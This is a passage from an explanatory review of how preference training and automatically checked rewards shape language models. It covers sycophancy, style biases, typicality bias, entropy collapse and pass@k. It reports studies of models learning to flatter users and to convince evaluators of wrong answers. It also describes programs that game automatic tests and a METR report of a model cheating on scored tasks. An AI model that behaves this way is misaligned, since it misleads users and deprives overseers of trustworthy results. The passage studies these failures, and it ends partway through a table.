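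The 25 per cent reduction in toxic outputs appeared only when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that request, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when asked for toxic text it was much more toxic. Of OpenAI's models, the one trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic, but raters liked it least, possibly because its replies were very short or degenerate. On two tests of social bias, InstructGPT showed no significant improvement.

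OpenAI's instructions to its contractors may explain part of this pattern. During training, it asked them to put helpfulness first, even for potentially harmful requests, but in the final evaluation it asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. A reward learned from the training labels would favour a model that follows instructions, including instructions to be offensive.

InstructGPT also hedged too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that contractors, whom OpenAI had told to reward "epistemic humility", had rewarded hedging in general. They noted that their models sometimes claimed a question had no one answer when it had a fairly clear one. Text-davinci-002's stock reply to "Are bugs real?" closely resembles such claims. A reward for hedging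 could have influenced that model indirectly, through the highly scored samples in its training data.

### How a taste for agreement becomes sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to endorse a user's view even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace it from raters' choices to the trained model's answers. Suppose that a user holds a false belief, and that a share p of the reference model's answers agree with it. At the KL-penalized optimum, this share changes by

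p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over the agreeing answers, m₀ is its average over the answers that correct the user, and Z is its average over all answers. Agreement therefore rises whenever m₁ is larger than m₀.

Suppose a user says that the Danube flows through France, and the reference model agrees with such claims 20 per cent of the time. If agreement earns 0.2 more reward than correction, training with β = 0.1 raises agreement to 65 per cent. If the reference model already answers reliably and agrees only once in a thousand answers, training has little agreement to amplify, and the same reward gap raises it to just 0.7 per cent.

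The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. When the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' choices exactly, agreeing answers have the higher average reward if the average log odds of choosing them are positive. Agreeing answers can therefore win most comparisons and still have the lower average reward. For example, if they get 55 per cent of the votes in nine out of ten pairings but only 1 per cent in the tenth, the average log odds are −0.28. At a low β, the result can reverse again, because m₁ and m₀ then depend mostly on the few answers with the highest scores.

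Raters may favour answers that agree with the user because agreement seems supportive, even if they don't share the user's belief. They may also favour these answers because they hold the same misconception as the user. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared misconceptions have a stronger effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. If so, data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers to their own prompts, should produce more sycophantic rewards than data from independent raters.

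To test how often reward models favour agreement, the researchers added a user's mistake to factual questions, for instance "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the prompts, and the corrections scored higher on most of the others.

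The sign of the gap predicted the effect of optimization. The researchers sampled several answers from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward. Sampling more answers made the selected answer more sycophantic on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and more truthful on the others. A related model became more sycophantic after PPO training. The 30 to 40 per cent figure may not hold for answers a model would give without such instructions, because the researchers had instructed a model to write the agreeing and correcting answers used for scoring.

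Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing agreement. It subtracts a fixed penalty from every answer that endorses a false belief. In the Danube example, the penalty is 0.2, which equals the reward gap. A developer would need a reliable detector of agreement to apply the penalty, and the model could learn to exploit the detector's errors during training.

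### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models can also favour a style more strongly than people do. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They used a language model to rewrite answers, strengthening one of these features while keeping the rest of the content as similar as possible. People judged 100 pairs of answers for each feature, with three judgements per pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial language models used as judges.

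Preference models chose the more biased version in more than 60 per cent of cases, including 89.5 per cent for list formatting and 60.1 per cent for length. They disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. Some of that disagreement is ordinary noise, since people often disagree with one another too, but noise alone would not consistently favour one style. Across the five features, a stronger style correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

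The causes seem to differ by feature. Reward models and people disagreed on only about 15 per cent of the list-formatting pairs, so the models mostly reproduced a real taste for lists. On jargon and vagueness they disagreed more than half the time. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data, raters chose the only answer with a list 65.5 per cent of the time and the only answer with jargon 54.4 per cent of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues argue that reward models turn such small imbalances into general rules. Training the models further on pairs in which the exaggerated version was labelled worse reduced their disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 per cent, so most of the disagreement remained.

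*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also found modest imbalances in preference data. The chosen answers were slightly longer and more positive in tone, and raters were more likely to reject toxic answers. In *compar:IA* (2026), the developers of the French government's public comparison site warn that users may favour longer, more confident answers with more emojis even when the information is no better. They do not measure the size of this possible bias in their data.

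Shapira and colleagues suggest that AI feedback or explicit rules could avoid human raters' biases. But Bharadwaj and colleagues found that commercial models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for people.

### More convincing, but no more correct

Raters can reward a false answer because they don't notice that it is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training makes such failures more common. They trained a version of Llama-2-7B to answer two-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens and to argue for its choice. They used one reward model based on people's evaluations of similar arguments and another based on Chatbot Arena's general preference data. They also trained a programming model, Deepseek-Coder-7B, rewarding programs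 that passed the two simplest tests for their problem as an automatic stand-in for a hurried human check.

People then judged the answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. They had three minutes for each question about a passage and ten for each program, and earned bonuses for correct judgments. In all three experiments, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed.

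| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers approved, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so it shows how the presentation of wrong answers changed. After training, the question-answering model selected or invented evidence for its wrong answers. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the evaluators' own tests but failed others.

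In the first experiment, the evaluators started out not much better than chance and ended up worse than chance. Their low initial accuracy limits how far the result extends to easier questions or to experts with more time. The models were also small, and the programming reward was deliberately weak. Still, Wen and colleagues show that optimizing ordinary preference data can raise approval without raising accuracy. One can't tell from the approval figures whether the models were lying, since a model that argues for a false answer may have no accurate belief to conceal.

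### Typicality bias

Agreement and confidence can make a bad answer score well. A preference for familiar text could do something different and reduce variety among good answers. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this preference typicality bias. They base the idea on psychological research showing that people tend to like things they have met before, and to judge easily processed statements as truer and better. They model the reward as

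r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y) + ε,

where r_true is the answer's real usefulness, π_ref is its probability under a base model, and ε is a term that is the same for all answers to a prompt. The probability serves as a measure of how typical the text is. A positive α means that the more typical of two equally useful answers earns a higher reward.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and fitted a Bradley–Terry model to predict which answer had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate was 0.57 using probabilities from the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 using those from the GLM 4.5 base model, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer one standard deviation ahead in typicality had 1.42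 to 1.47 times the odds of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

Putting this reward into the formula for the KL-penalized optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(r_true(y)/β).

The second factor is the same for equally useful answers, so training raises their reference probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. This shifts probability from rare answers to common ones, as lowering the temperature would. In the Bayesian terms that Korbak (2024) uses in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, typicality bias makes the evidence partly a copy of the prior, so training counts the prior more than once.

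*Verbalized Sampling* fits α = 0.57 to the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, so α must first be divided by the answer's length. For two equally good answers of 100 tokens each, with β = 0.1, the exponent is then 1.057, and a ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 5.5 to 1. Whole answers of that length often differ in probability by much more than a factor of 5, and their ratio then grows by more. Using 0.57 without the division would give an exponent of 6.7 and turn 5 to 1 into about 48,000 to 1. The fitted odds avoid this problem of units because they are stated per standard deviation of typicality. At β = 0.1, a lead of one standard deviation multiplies an answer's relative probability by about 33 to 47, which is still a large effect.

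The estimate may also count some real quality as bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, relevance and completeness, and the clearer one may also be easier to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range, so raters may have good reason to reject very unusual answers. A second test in *Verbalized Sampling* separates quality from bias less well because it doesn't control for correctness. Five base models gave the preferred answer a higher probability in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs from four preference datasets. GPT-4 supplied the preferences for one of those datasets, so that dataset is poor evidence about human taste.

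Replacing people with model judges would not necessarily remove the bias. According to *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, a judge's apparent preference for its own writing is partly a preference for any text it can easily predict. The paper also reports that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

### Weighing the data against the objective

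*Verbalized Sampling* presents typicality bias as a more fundamental cause of mode collapse than the training algorithm, but the exponent 1 + α/β depends on both. If raters had no typicality bias, α would be 0 and equally good answers would keep their old ratio, but even a large α would change little if the KL penalty, β, were very strong. Elsewhere, the paper describes the bias as making algorithmic causes worse, which fits the formula better than treating the data as a separate cause.

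GX-Chen and colleagues showed that a small reward gap can eliminate a good answer when β is low, but the objective-based account does not explain why the gaps so often favour familiar answers. Typicality bias, a consistent preference among raters for familiar answers, would explain this. Better reward modelling would not help, because an accurate reward model would reproduce that preference. Removing the bias would still leave gaps due to length or list formatting, and a low β would magnify those too.

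Sharpening raises probabilities to a power greater than 1, which widens the gaps between equally good answers but never changes their order. The base model's most likely answer among them should therefore stay the most likely after training. In the random-number test, GPT-3's base model slightly favoured 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Typicality relative to the base model cannot explain that reversal, although an intermediate round of training could have changed the order first.

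Creative writing presents a similar difficulty. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and found at least one of 11 words, including character names, places and professions, in 88.3 per cent of them. These words are uncommon in published English fiction, and the researchers could not explain their dominance by their frequency in publicly available pretraining and post-training data. This doesn't rule out typicality bias, because a word can be rare in books but likely after the instruction "write a story". To test for that bias properly, researchers would have to measure how likely the base model is to write about Elias given the same prompt.

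The data-based account also explains little when no rater compares the answers. An automatic check that gives every correct solution the same reward has no typicality term, yet Sinha and colleagues' program still went almost exclusively to one of two equally rewarded endpoints.

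## How automatically checked rewards narrow a model's reasoning

Solutions become more alike under RLVR partly because of how the usual training algorithm, GRPO, turns right and wrong answers into changes in probability.

### One step of GRPO

GRPO stands for group relative policy optimization. The model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, often eight. The automatic check gives each one a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. Each solution then gets an advantage, which measures how well it did relative to the rest of the group:

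A_i = (r_i − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two of the eight solutions are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If only one solution were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a success counts for more when it is rare.

Training then raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in the others. Every token in a solution gets the same advantage, so a needless detour on the way to a right answer is reinforced as much as the decisive step. Training may make several updates from one batch of solutions, and a rule called clipping stops changing a token's probability once it has moved about 20 per cent in the intended direction. Many RLVR recipes leave out the KL penalty, which in ideal training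 would keep the ratio between the probabilities of equally rewarded solutions the same as in the base model.

A correct solution that the model didn't sample gets no credit. In the simplified model that Sinha and colleagues used, with one adjustable score per answer, a group of eight changes the score of answer j by

Δz_j = (η/8) · Σ A_i · (1[y_i = j] − π_j),

where η is the step size, π_j is the current probability of answer j, and 1[y_i = j] equals 1 if sample i was answer j and 0 otherwise. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so the π_j terms cancel. If answer j does not appear in the group, its score stays exactly where it was.

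Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 20 per cent of the time and by geometry 1 per cent of the time, and otherwise makes the same mistake. A group of eight attempts will contain no geometric solution 92 per cent of the time. If the group has two algebraic solutions and six mistakes, a large step (η = 1) raises algebra to 37 per cent. Geometry rises to 1.2 per cent, but only because the mistake has become less likely and the probabilities must add up to one. Algebra goes from 20 times as likely as geometry to 31 times as likely. Later in training, algebra might be at 90 per cent, geometry at 1 per cent and the mistake at 9 per cent. A group with seven algebraic solutions and one mistake then lowers geometry to 0.75 per cent. In a real network, shared parameters can also raise or lower the probability of geometry, but the reward does not direct that effect toward correct solutions.

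The model learns nothing from a group in which all eight solutions fail, because every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an optimization dead zone, because the problems from which a model has most to learn are the most likely to fall into it. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of attempts, 85 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct solution.

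A whole training run can get stuck this way, as one did in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026). The model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 60.8 to 0.2 per cent within 400 steps. Its solutions had begun to hit the length limit without stating a final answer. Since almost every attempt failed, most updates carried no information about what would succeed, and accuracy stayed near zero.

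### Entropy collapse

Researchers usually monitor RLVR by tracking the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, averaged over all the tokens it writes. This average tends to fall quickly. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the openly available mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. Its average entropy started at about 0.25, dropped sharply within 50 steps and then approached zero. The same thing happened with one update per batch instead of eight.

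Cui and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for this decline, which Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, state as follows. At a given point in a solution, let p_a be the probability of token a and A_a its advantage. If every token has its own adjustable score, one small update changes the entropy by about

ΔH ≈ −η · Cov(log p_a, p_a · A_a).

The covariance is positive when likely tokens tend to have higher advantages. Suppose a solution can continue with algebra, which the model chooses 80 per cent of the time, or with geometry. If algebra works better, with an advantage of 0.5 against −2 for geometry, the covariance is 0.18, and entropy falls by 0.18 times the step size. If geometry works better and the signs are reversed, entropy rises by the same amount. The first case is more common for a base model that is already fairly good at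 mathematics, because the steps it assigns high probability are usually the ones that work.

Yu and colleagues tested a more general version of the formula, which uses the change in every token's score, on 44 pairs of successive checkpoints from their training runs. It correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of them. But *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared Cui and colleagues' estimate with the measured change at individual tokens after single updates and found almost no correlation, while its own formula had a correlation of about 0.4. Both results can be right, because a formula can describe the trend between checkpoints well and still predict poorly how one noisy update changes one token.

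In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) attribute most of the decline in entropy to rewarding correct solutions. When a sampled token has a positive advantage, an update raises its probability and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives. Most sampled tokens were already likely, so these updates make them even more likely. A negative advantage has the opposite effect. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on tokens with zero or positive advantages, and its entropy ended at 0.015, close to the 0.018 reached by ordinary GRPO with four updates per batch. Training only on tokens with zero or negative advantages left entropy at 0.88.

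Whether an update raises or lowers entropy depends on the token's probability as well as the sign of the advantage. Hao and colleagues show that rewarding a rare token raises entropy, because it makes the probabilities more even, and that penalizing a rare token lowers it. Clipping worsens the imbalance between common and rare tokens by holding back rare tokens that led to a correct answer. With a 20 per cent limit on increases, a token with a probability of 1 per cent reaches the limit at 1.2 per cent, whereas a token at 90 per cent can never reach it because the limit would be 108 per cent. When Jin and colleagues raised the upper limit to 28 per cent, entropy ended at 0.54 instead of collapsing. Entropy fell further when they made more updates from each batch or trained on a less varied set of problems, and the model became more overconfident as entropy fell.

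### Removed errors and lost methods

The model that Jin and colleagues trained without positive advantages kept its entropy high, but it was less accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. On programming and instruction-following tasks, it was also less likely to find a correct answer within 64 attempts, which suggests that much of the variety it retained was of little use.

Yu and colleagues explain why total entropy is such an unreliable guide. Let p be the probability that a solution passes the check. The entropy of the whole output distribution then splits exactly into three parts:

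H(solutions) = H(pass or fail) + p · H(solutions that pass) + (1 − p) · H(solutions that fail).

The entropy of the passing solutions splits again, into variety among methods and variety in how the model writes out each method. (Yu and colleagues also separate out solutions that reach the right answer by invalid steps.)

Suppose a base model gets a problem right half the time, using two methods equally often and writing each in two equally likely ways. When it fails, it makes one of four equally likely mistakes. It therefore has eight equally likely outputs, and its entropy is 3 bits. One course of training removes the mistakes and keeps one wording of each method. Another removes the mistakes and one of the methods but keeps both wordings of the other. Both trained models are always right and have 1 bit of entropy, but only the second has lost a method.

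Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using GRPO and five related algorithms. Higher entropy was not associated with higher accuracy. An algorithm called GTPO drove average token entropy close to zero early in training, but the 7-billion-parameter model trained with it still solved 71 per cent of MATH500 problems. In all 12 trained models, failed solutions had higher token entropy than correct ones. Average entropy should therefore fall as a model makes fewer mistakes, even if its correct solutions stay as varied as before.

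They also had a language model group correct solutions by method, checked the grouping against human judgements, and calculated an effective number of methods, which is highest when the model uses all of them equally often. This number fell in every trained model. The larger models kept between 86 and 96 per cent of the base model's effective number, with GRPO at 90 per cent and GTPO at 86. This is a much smaller loss than token entropy near zero would suggest. One reason is that uncertainty accumulates over a long text. An average entropy of 0.01 per token, in natural-logarithm units, adds up to 5 over 500 tokens, equivalent to a choice among about 150 equally likely solutions. However, each algorithm was run only once, and training was short, with 8,000 problems seen once each. Longer training might reduce the number of methods further.

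### Pass@k

A more direct test gives the model several attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers don't know p, so they estimate pass@k by drawing n solutions, counting the c correct ones, and calculating how often a random choice of k from the n would include at least one correct solution. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@k at a large k measures how many problems the model can solve within a realistic number of attempts.

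Suppose that a base model solves one problem with probability 0.30 and another with probability 0.02. After training, the probabilities are 0.90 and 0. The averages over the two problems are:

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| 256 | 0.997 | 0.50 |

The trained model is almost three times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it when both get seven attempts. The trained model is the better choice for a user who wants one answer, and the base model is better for someone who can check many candidates, for instance by running programs against tests.

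In practice, the second probability would be very small rather than exactly zero. If it were 0.002, the trained model would still have a 40 per cent chance of solving that problem at least once in 256 attempts. A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may therefore still solve it with more attempts.

### Does RLVR exceed the base model?

DeepSeek-R1 and similar models made RLVR look like a way for language models to discover new kinds of reasoning. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to test this idea in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared four base models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B) with versions trained directly from them by RLVR, on six sets of problems ranging from primary-school arithmetic to competitions. They also compared models for programming and for mathematics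 with images, but those starting models had already had some post-training.

The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt or a few per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 problems in repeated sampling, including all 19 that its trained version solved.

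With so many attempts, a model might reach a right answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the easiest of the six sets, the base model had given at least one sound derivation for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23. Lucky guesses were more common on the hardest AIME problems, but the base model did not clearly make more of them than the trained model. Correct programs are harder to guess because they have to pass every test, and the curves for programming had the same shape.

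One run shows how the loss built up. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, new problems | Pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
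| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Almost all the gain in accuracy on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 hardly changed. Most of the drop in pass@256 came later, when accuracy rose by only 3 more points. In a comparison of six algorithms that included the GRPO model at 150 steps, models trained with three of the algorithms had slightly higher pass@256 on the new problems than the base model. The claim that base models "consistently" do better at large k is therefore too strong for short training runs.

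Yue and colleagues also raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's, so lower entropy was only part of the problem. Similarly, a higher temperature failed to restore text-davinci-002's variety. In another experiment, Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001, which left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should keep a model close to its starting point, but the result comes from a single setting with a very small weight.

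Yue and colleagues conclude from these results that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce but does not give it new ones. Their evidence that trained models' solutions "already exist" in the base model is weaker than the pass@k results. It includes a test of how much probability the base model assigns to those solutions, but only for two problems. The claim is also partly a matter of degree, since a language model gives every possible text some probability. A trained model can therefore exceed its base model only by solving problems that the base model would not solve in any practical number of attempts.

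Other groups have found similar losses. Ba and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K with GRPO, and in 15 of 18 comparisons the trained model was worse than the starting model at both pass@16 and pass@32. They also trained the models with evolution strategies, which make many slightly altered copies of a model, score each with the same automatic check, and move the parameters toward the alterations that scored best. This raised pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32 on average, although GRPO raised pass@1 by more. Whether automatically checked rewards reduce pass@k therefore depends partly on how training uses them.

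Jin and colleagues found that GRPO with one update per batch raised average pass@64 on mathematics from 68.4 to 74.4 per cent. On programming and instruction following, which were not part of the training, it fell from 55.3 to 53.2 per cent. The mathematics result need not contradict Yue and colleagues' findings, because 64 attempts may be too few for the base model to catch up.

#### The overtraining account

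Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, accept that pass@k often falls at large k but dispute what this implies. They argue that most training goes to problems where pass@256 has no room left to improve. Raising a problem's success rate from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent lifts its pass@256 from 40 to 54 per cent, whereas going from 30 to 90 per cent adds practically nothing. These later updates still concentrate probability on the solutions the model already favours.

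In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs on about 7,500 problems. The share of problems it solved in at least seven of eight attempts grew from 16 to 64 per cent. Between the fifth epoch and the last, pass@1 on two harder problem sets rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

Chen and colleagues then tracked the problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable, mostly early in training, but the model stopped solving a larger number that it had solved before. The total number of solvable problems can therefore fall even when the model learns to solve new ones. Some of these apparent gains could be sampling noise, since a problem with a success rate of 0.2 per cent has a 60 per cent chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts and may then be solved in the next 256.

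This objection applies less to an experiment in which Chen and colleagues trained only on selected problems. When they used only problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder sets. Training only on problems with more successes tended to lower pass@256. Plain GRPO could not have produced the gain, because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which leaves nothing to learn from when all eight attempts fail. They instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1 and did not subtract the mean. This lowers the probability of the sampled mistakes and leaves more for other outputs, including correct solutions that the model did not sample.

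Their argument overstates its case by treating any problem with at least one success in eight attempts as already solved at pass@256. This is usually right, but a problem with a true success rate of 0.2 per cent will occasionally produce a success in eight attempts too, and reinforcing that success would help the most. Their experiments also all used one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

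#### Longer training and curricula

Longer training might find solutions that short runs miss. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged reinforcement learning expanded the range of problems a model could solve. This conflicts with Yue and colleagues' conclusion as a general claim, but it doesn't refute their measurements, which covered particular models and at most 450 steps in the run described above. They also left open whether larger-scale RLVR could surpass the base model. But duration alone can't explain the difference, because longer runs had lower pass@256 than shorter ones in both Yue and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' experiments. Cai and colleagues describe the successful approach as longer and "carefully controlled" training, so the controls probably matter as much as the length.

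Cai and colleagues' own method uses a curriculum of problems chosen according to what the model can currently solve. In each of three rounds, the model attempts every problem up to 256 times. The researchers pick ten problems that it solves only after many attempts and ten that it just fails to solve, and a stronger teacher model writes worked solutions to them. The model trains on these solutions with supervised fine-tuning, then on problems of suitable difficulty with GRPO.

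Across five models and three sets of mathematics problems, this raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The number of problems left unsolved after 256 attempts fell from 538 to 350. The trained models solved 226 of the original 538 but failed on 38 that the starting models had solved. Noise alone should produce about as many losses as gains, so most of this improvement is probably real.

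Some of the improvement may not be in reasoning, however. One of the starting models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, solved only 15.2 per cent of MATH500 problems on a single attempt, compared with 49.8 per cent for an older model of similar size that was not built for long reasoning. The low score suggests that some answers were cut off or in the wrong format, which training could have fixed without teaching any mathematics. Chen and colleagues saw signs of this in their tests, where the base model's scores rose on every set of problems when they accepted a correct answer marked anywhere in the solution.

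Cai and colleagues' results are consistent with the limits that Yue and colleagues described, although Cai and colleagues present them as moving beyond those limits. Their curriculum brings in outside solutions, even if only 20 per round. Yue and colleagues also found that a model can move beyond the limits through distillation, in which it learns from a stronger model's reasoning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model stayed well above its base model at every k they tested.

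These papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Yue and colleagues read the fall in pass@k as a sign that RLVR adds no new reasoning, whereas Chen and colleagues, and *ProRL* more strongly, report solutions to problems that the base model could not solve. Even in Yue and colleagues' data, on one set of programming problems, the trained model solved one problem that the starting model had missed, though it failed four that the starting model had solved. The evidence that ordinary, prolonged GRPO lowers pass@k at large k is much stronger than the evidence that it adds no new reasoning. The experiments with published details used models of at most 32 billion parameters, mostly from the Qwen family, and tested them mostly on mathematics.

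### What a check does not verify

A model can pass an automatic check without reaching the result honestly, or even by valid steps. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the check covered only the final answer, so a solution with an invented step or a lucky guess could earn full reward. GRPO then gives every token in that solution the same positive advantage, including those in any false claim that the model verified the result. Wen and colleagues' programming model illustrates how a weak check can reward convincing but wrong programs.

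A program that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs passes an automatic check, just as a program that solves the problem does. A stricter check makes this kind of cheating harder, but it still measures only whether the outputs match the expected ones. If training samples a cheating program and rewards it, the model becomes more likely to cheat in the same way, and it may also learn broader misbehaviour. Narrowing can therefore favour cheating over solving the problem, particularly if cheating earns the reward more often.

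Recent models have cheated on automatically scored tests. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on whether it counted attempts in which the model cheated as successes or failures. This result cannot show whether RLVR or another part of training caused the cheating.

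## How much variety is lost, and at which training stage

For math problems, researchers can automatically identify the correct solutions and compare the methods used in them. Stories, summaries and opinions can't be checked this way, so researchers study their variety by sampling many answers to the same prompt and measuring how much they differ.

### Four measures of variety

The simplest measure counts distinct word sequences. Suppose that someone asks two models three times where to go on holiday in France:

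| Model A | Model B |
|---|---|
| Go to the Loire for its castles. | Visit the Loire for its castles. |
| I'd suggest exploring old châteaux along France's longest river. | Visit the Alps for their skiing. |
| Few trips beat a tour of Loire valley palaces. | Visit the Riviera for its beaches. |

Counting distinct words would rate Model A as more varied, with 24 different words out of 25 against Model B's 11 out of 18, although Model A recommends the same trip every time and Model B recommends three different ones. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams, a common version of this measure, counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens and corrects for the total amount of text, but it has the same weakness.

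Embedding distance comes closer to measuring meaning. A separate network turns each answer into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two answers is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists, and the model's score is the average over all pairs. The score is near 1 when the answers have little in common and near 0 when they mean nearly the same thing, so Model A's three answers should score low.

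Two answers can also disagree while looking very similar. "The council should build the tram" and "The council should not build the tram" share a topic and most of their words. A third measure therefore uses a classifier that estimates how likely one answer is to imply the other, P(implies), and how likely it is to contradict it, P(contradicts). The score for a pair is

1 − P(implies) + P(contradicts).

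It is near 0 if the answers imply each other, near 1 if they are unrelated, and above 1 if contradiction is more likely than agreement.

The Vendi Score turns embedding similarities into an effective number of different answers. If 16 answers form four equal groups, identical within each group and unrelated between groups, the score is 4. If 13 answers are identical and the other three are unrelated to them and to each other, the score is 2.0, even though there are still four kinds of answer. When the Vendi Score and embedding distance use the same embeddings, agreement between them is not independent evidence.

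### Three routes from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras, applies all four measures to Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute released the models after each training stage, so the researchers could make the comparison that was impossible for text-davinci-002, for which OpenAI had not published the necessary data. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with 7 billion parameters, from three training routes that began with the same base model.

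The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer. Their SFT data consisted of about 2.3 million reasoning examples from the models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. They then went through DPO on about 200,000 pairs and RLVR with a version of GRPO that had no KL penalty. The Instruct models answer directly and went through the same three stages, but their 2.2 million SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. Six RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with rewards for mathematics, programming, following instructions or a general mixture.

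Each model wrote 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6. The 15 tasks, most of which had 500 prompts, included summarization, programming, math, story writing and questions on contested topics. Karouzos and colleagues removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table shows changes in embedding distance, averaged over the tasks, as percentages of the base model's distance.

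| Models | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
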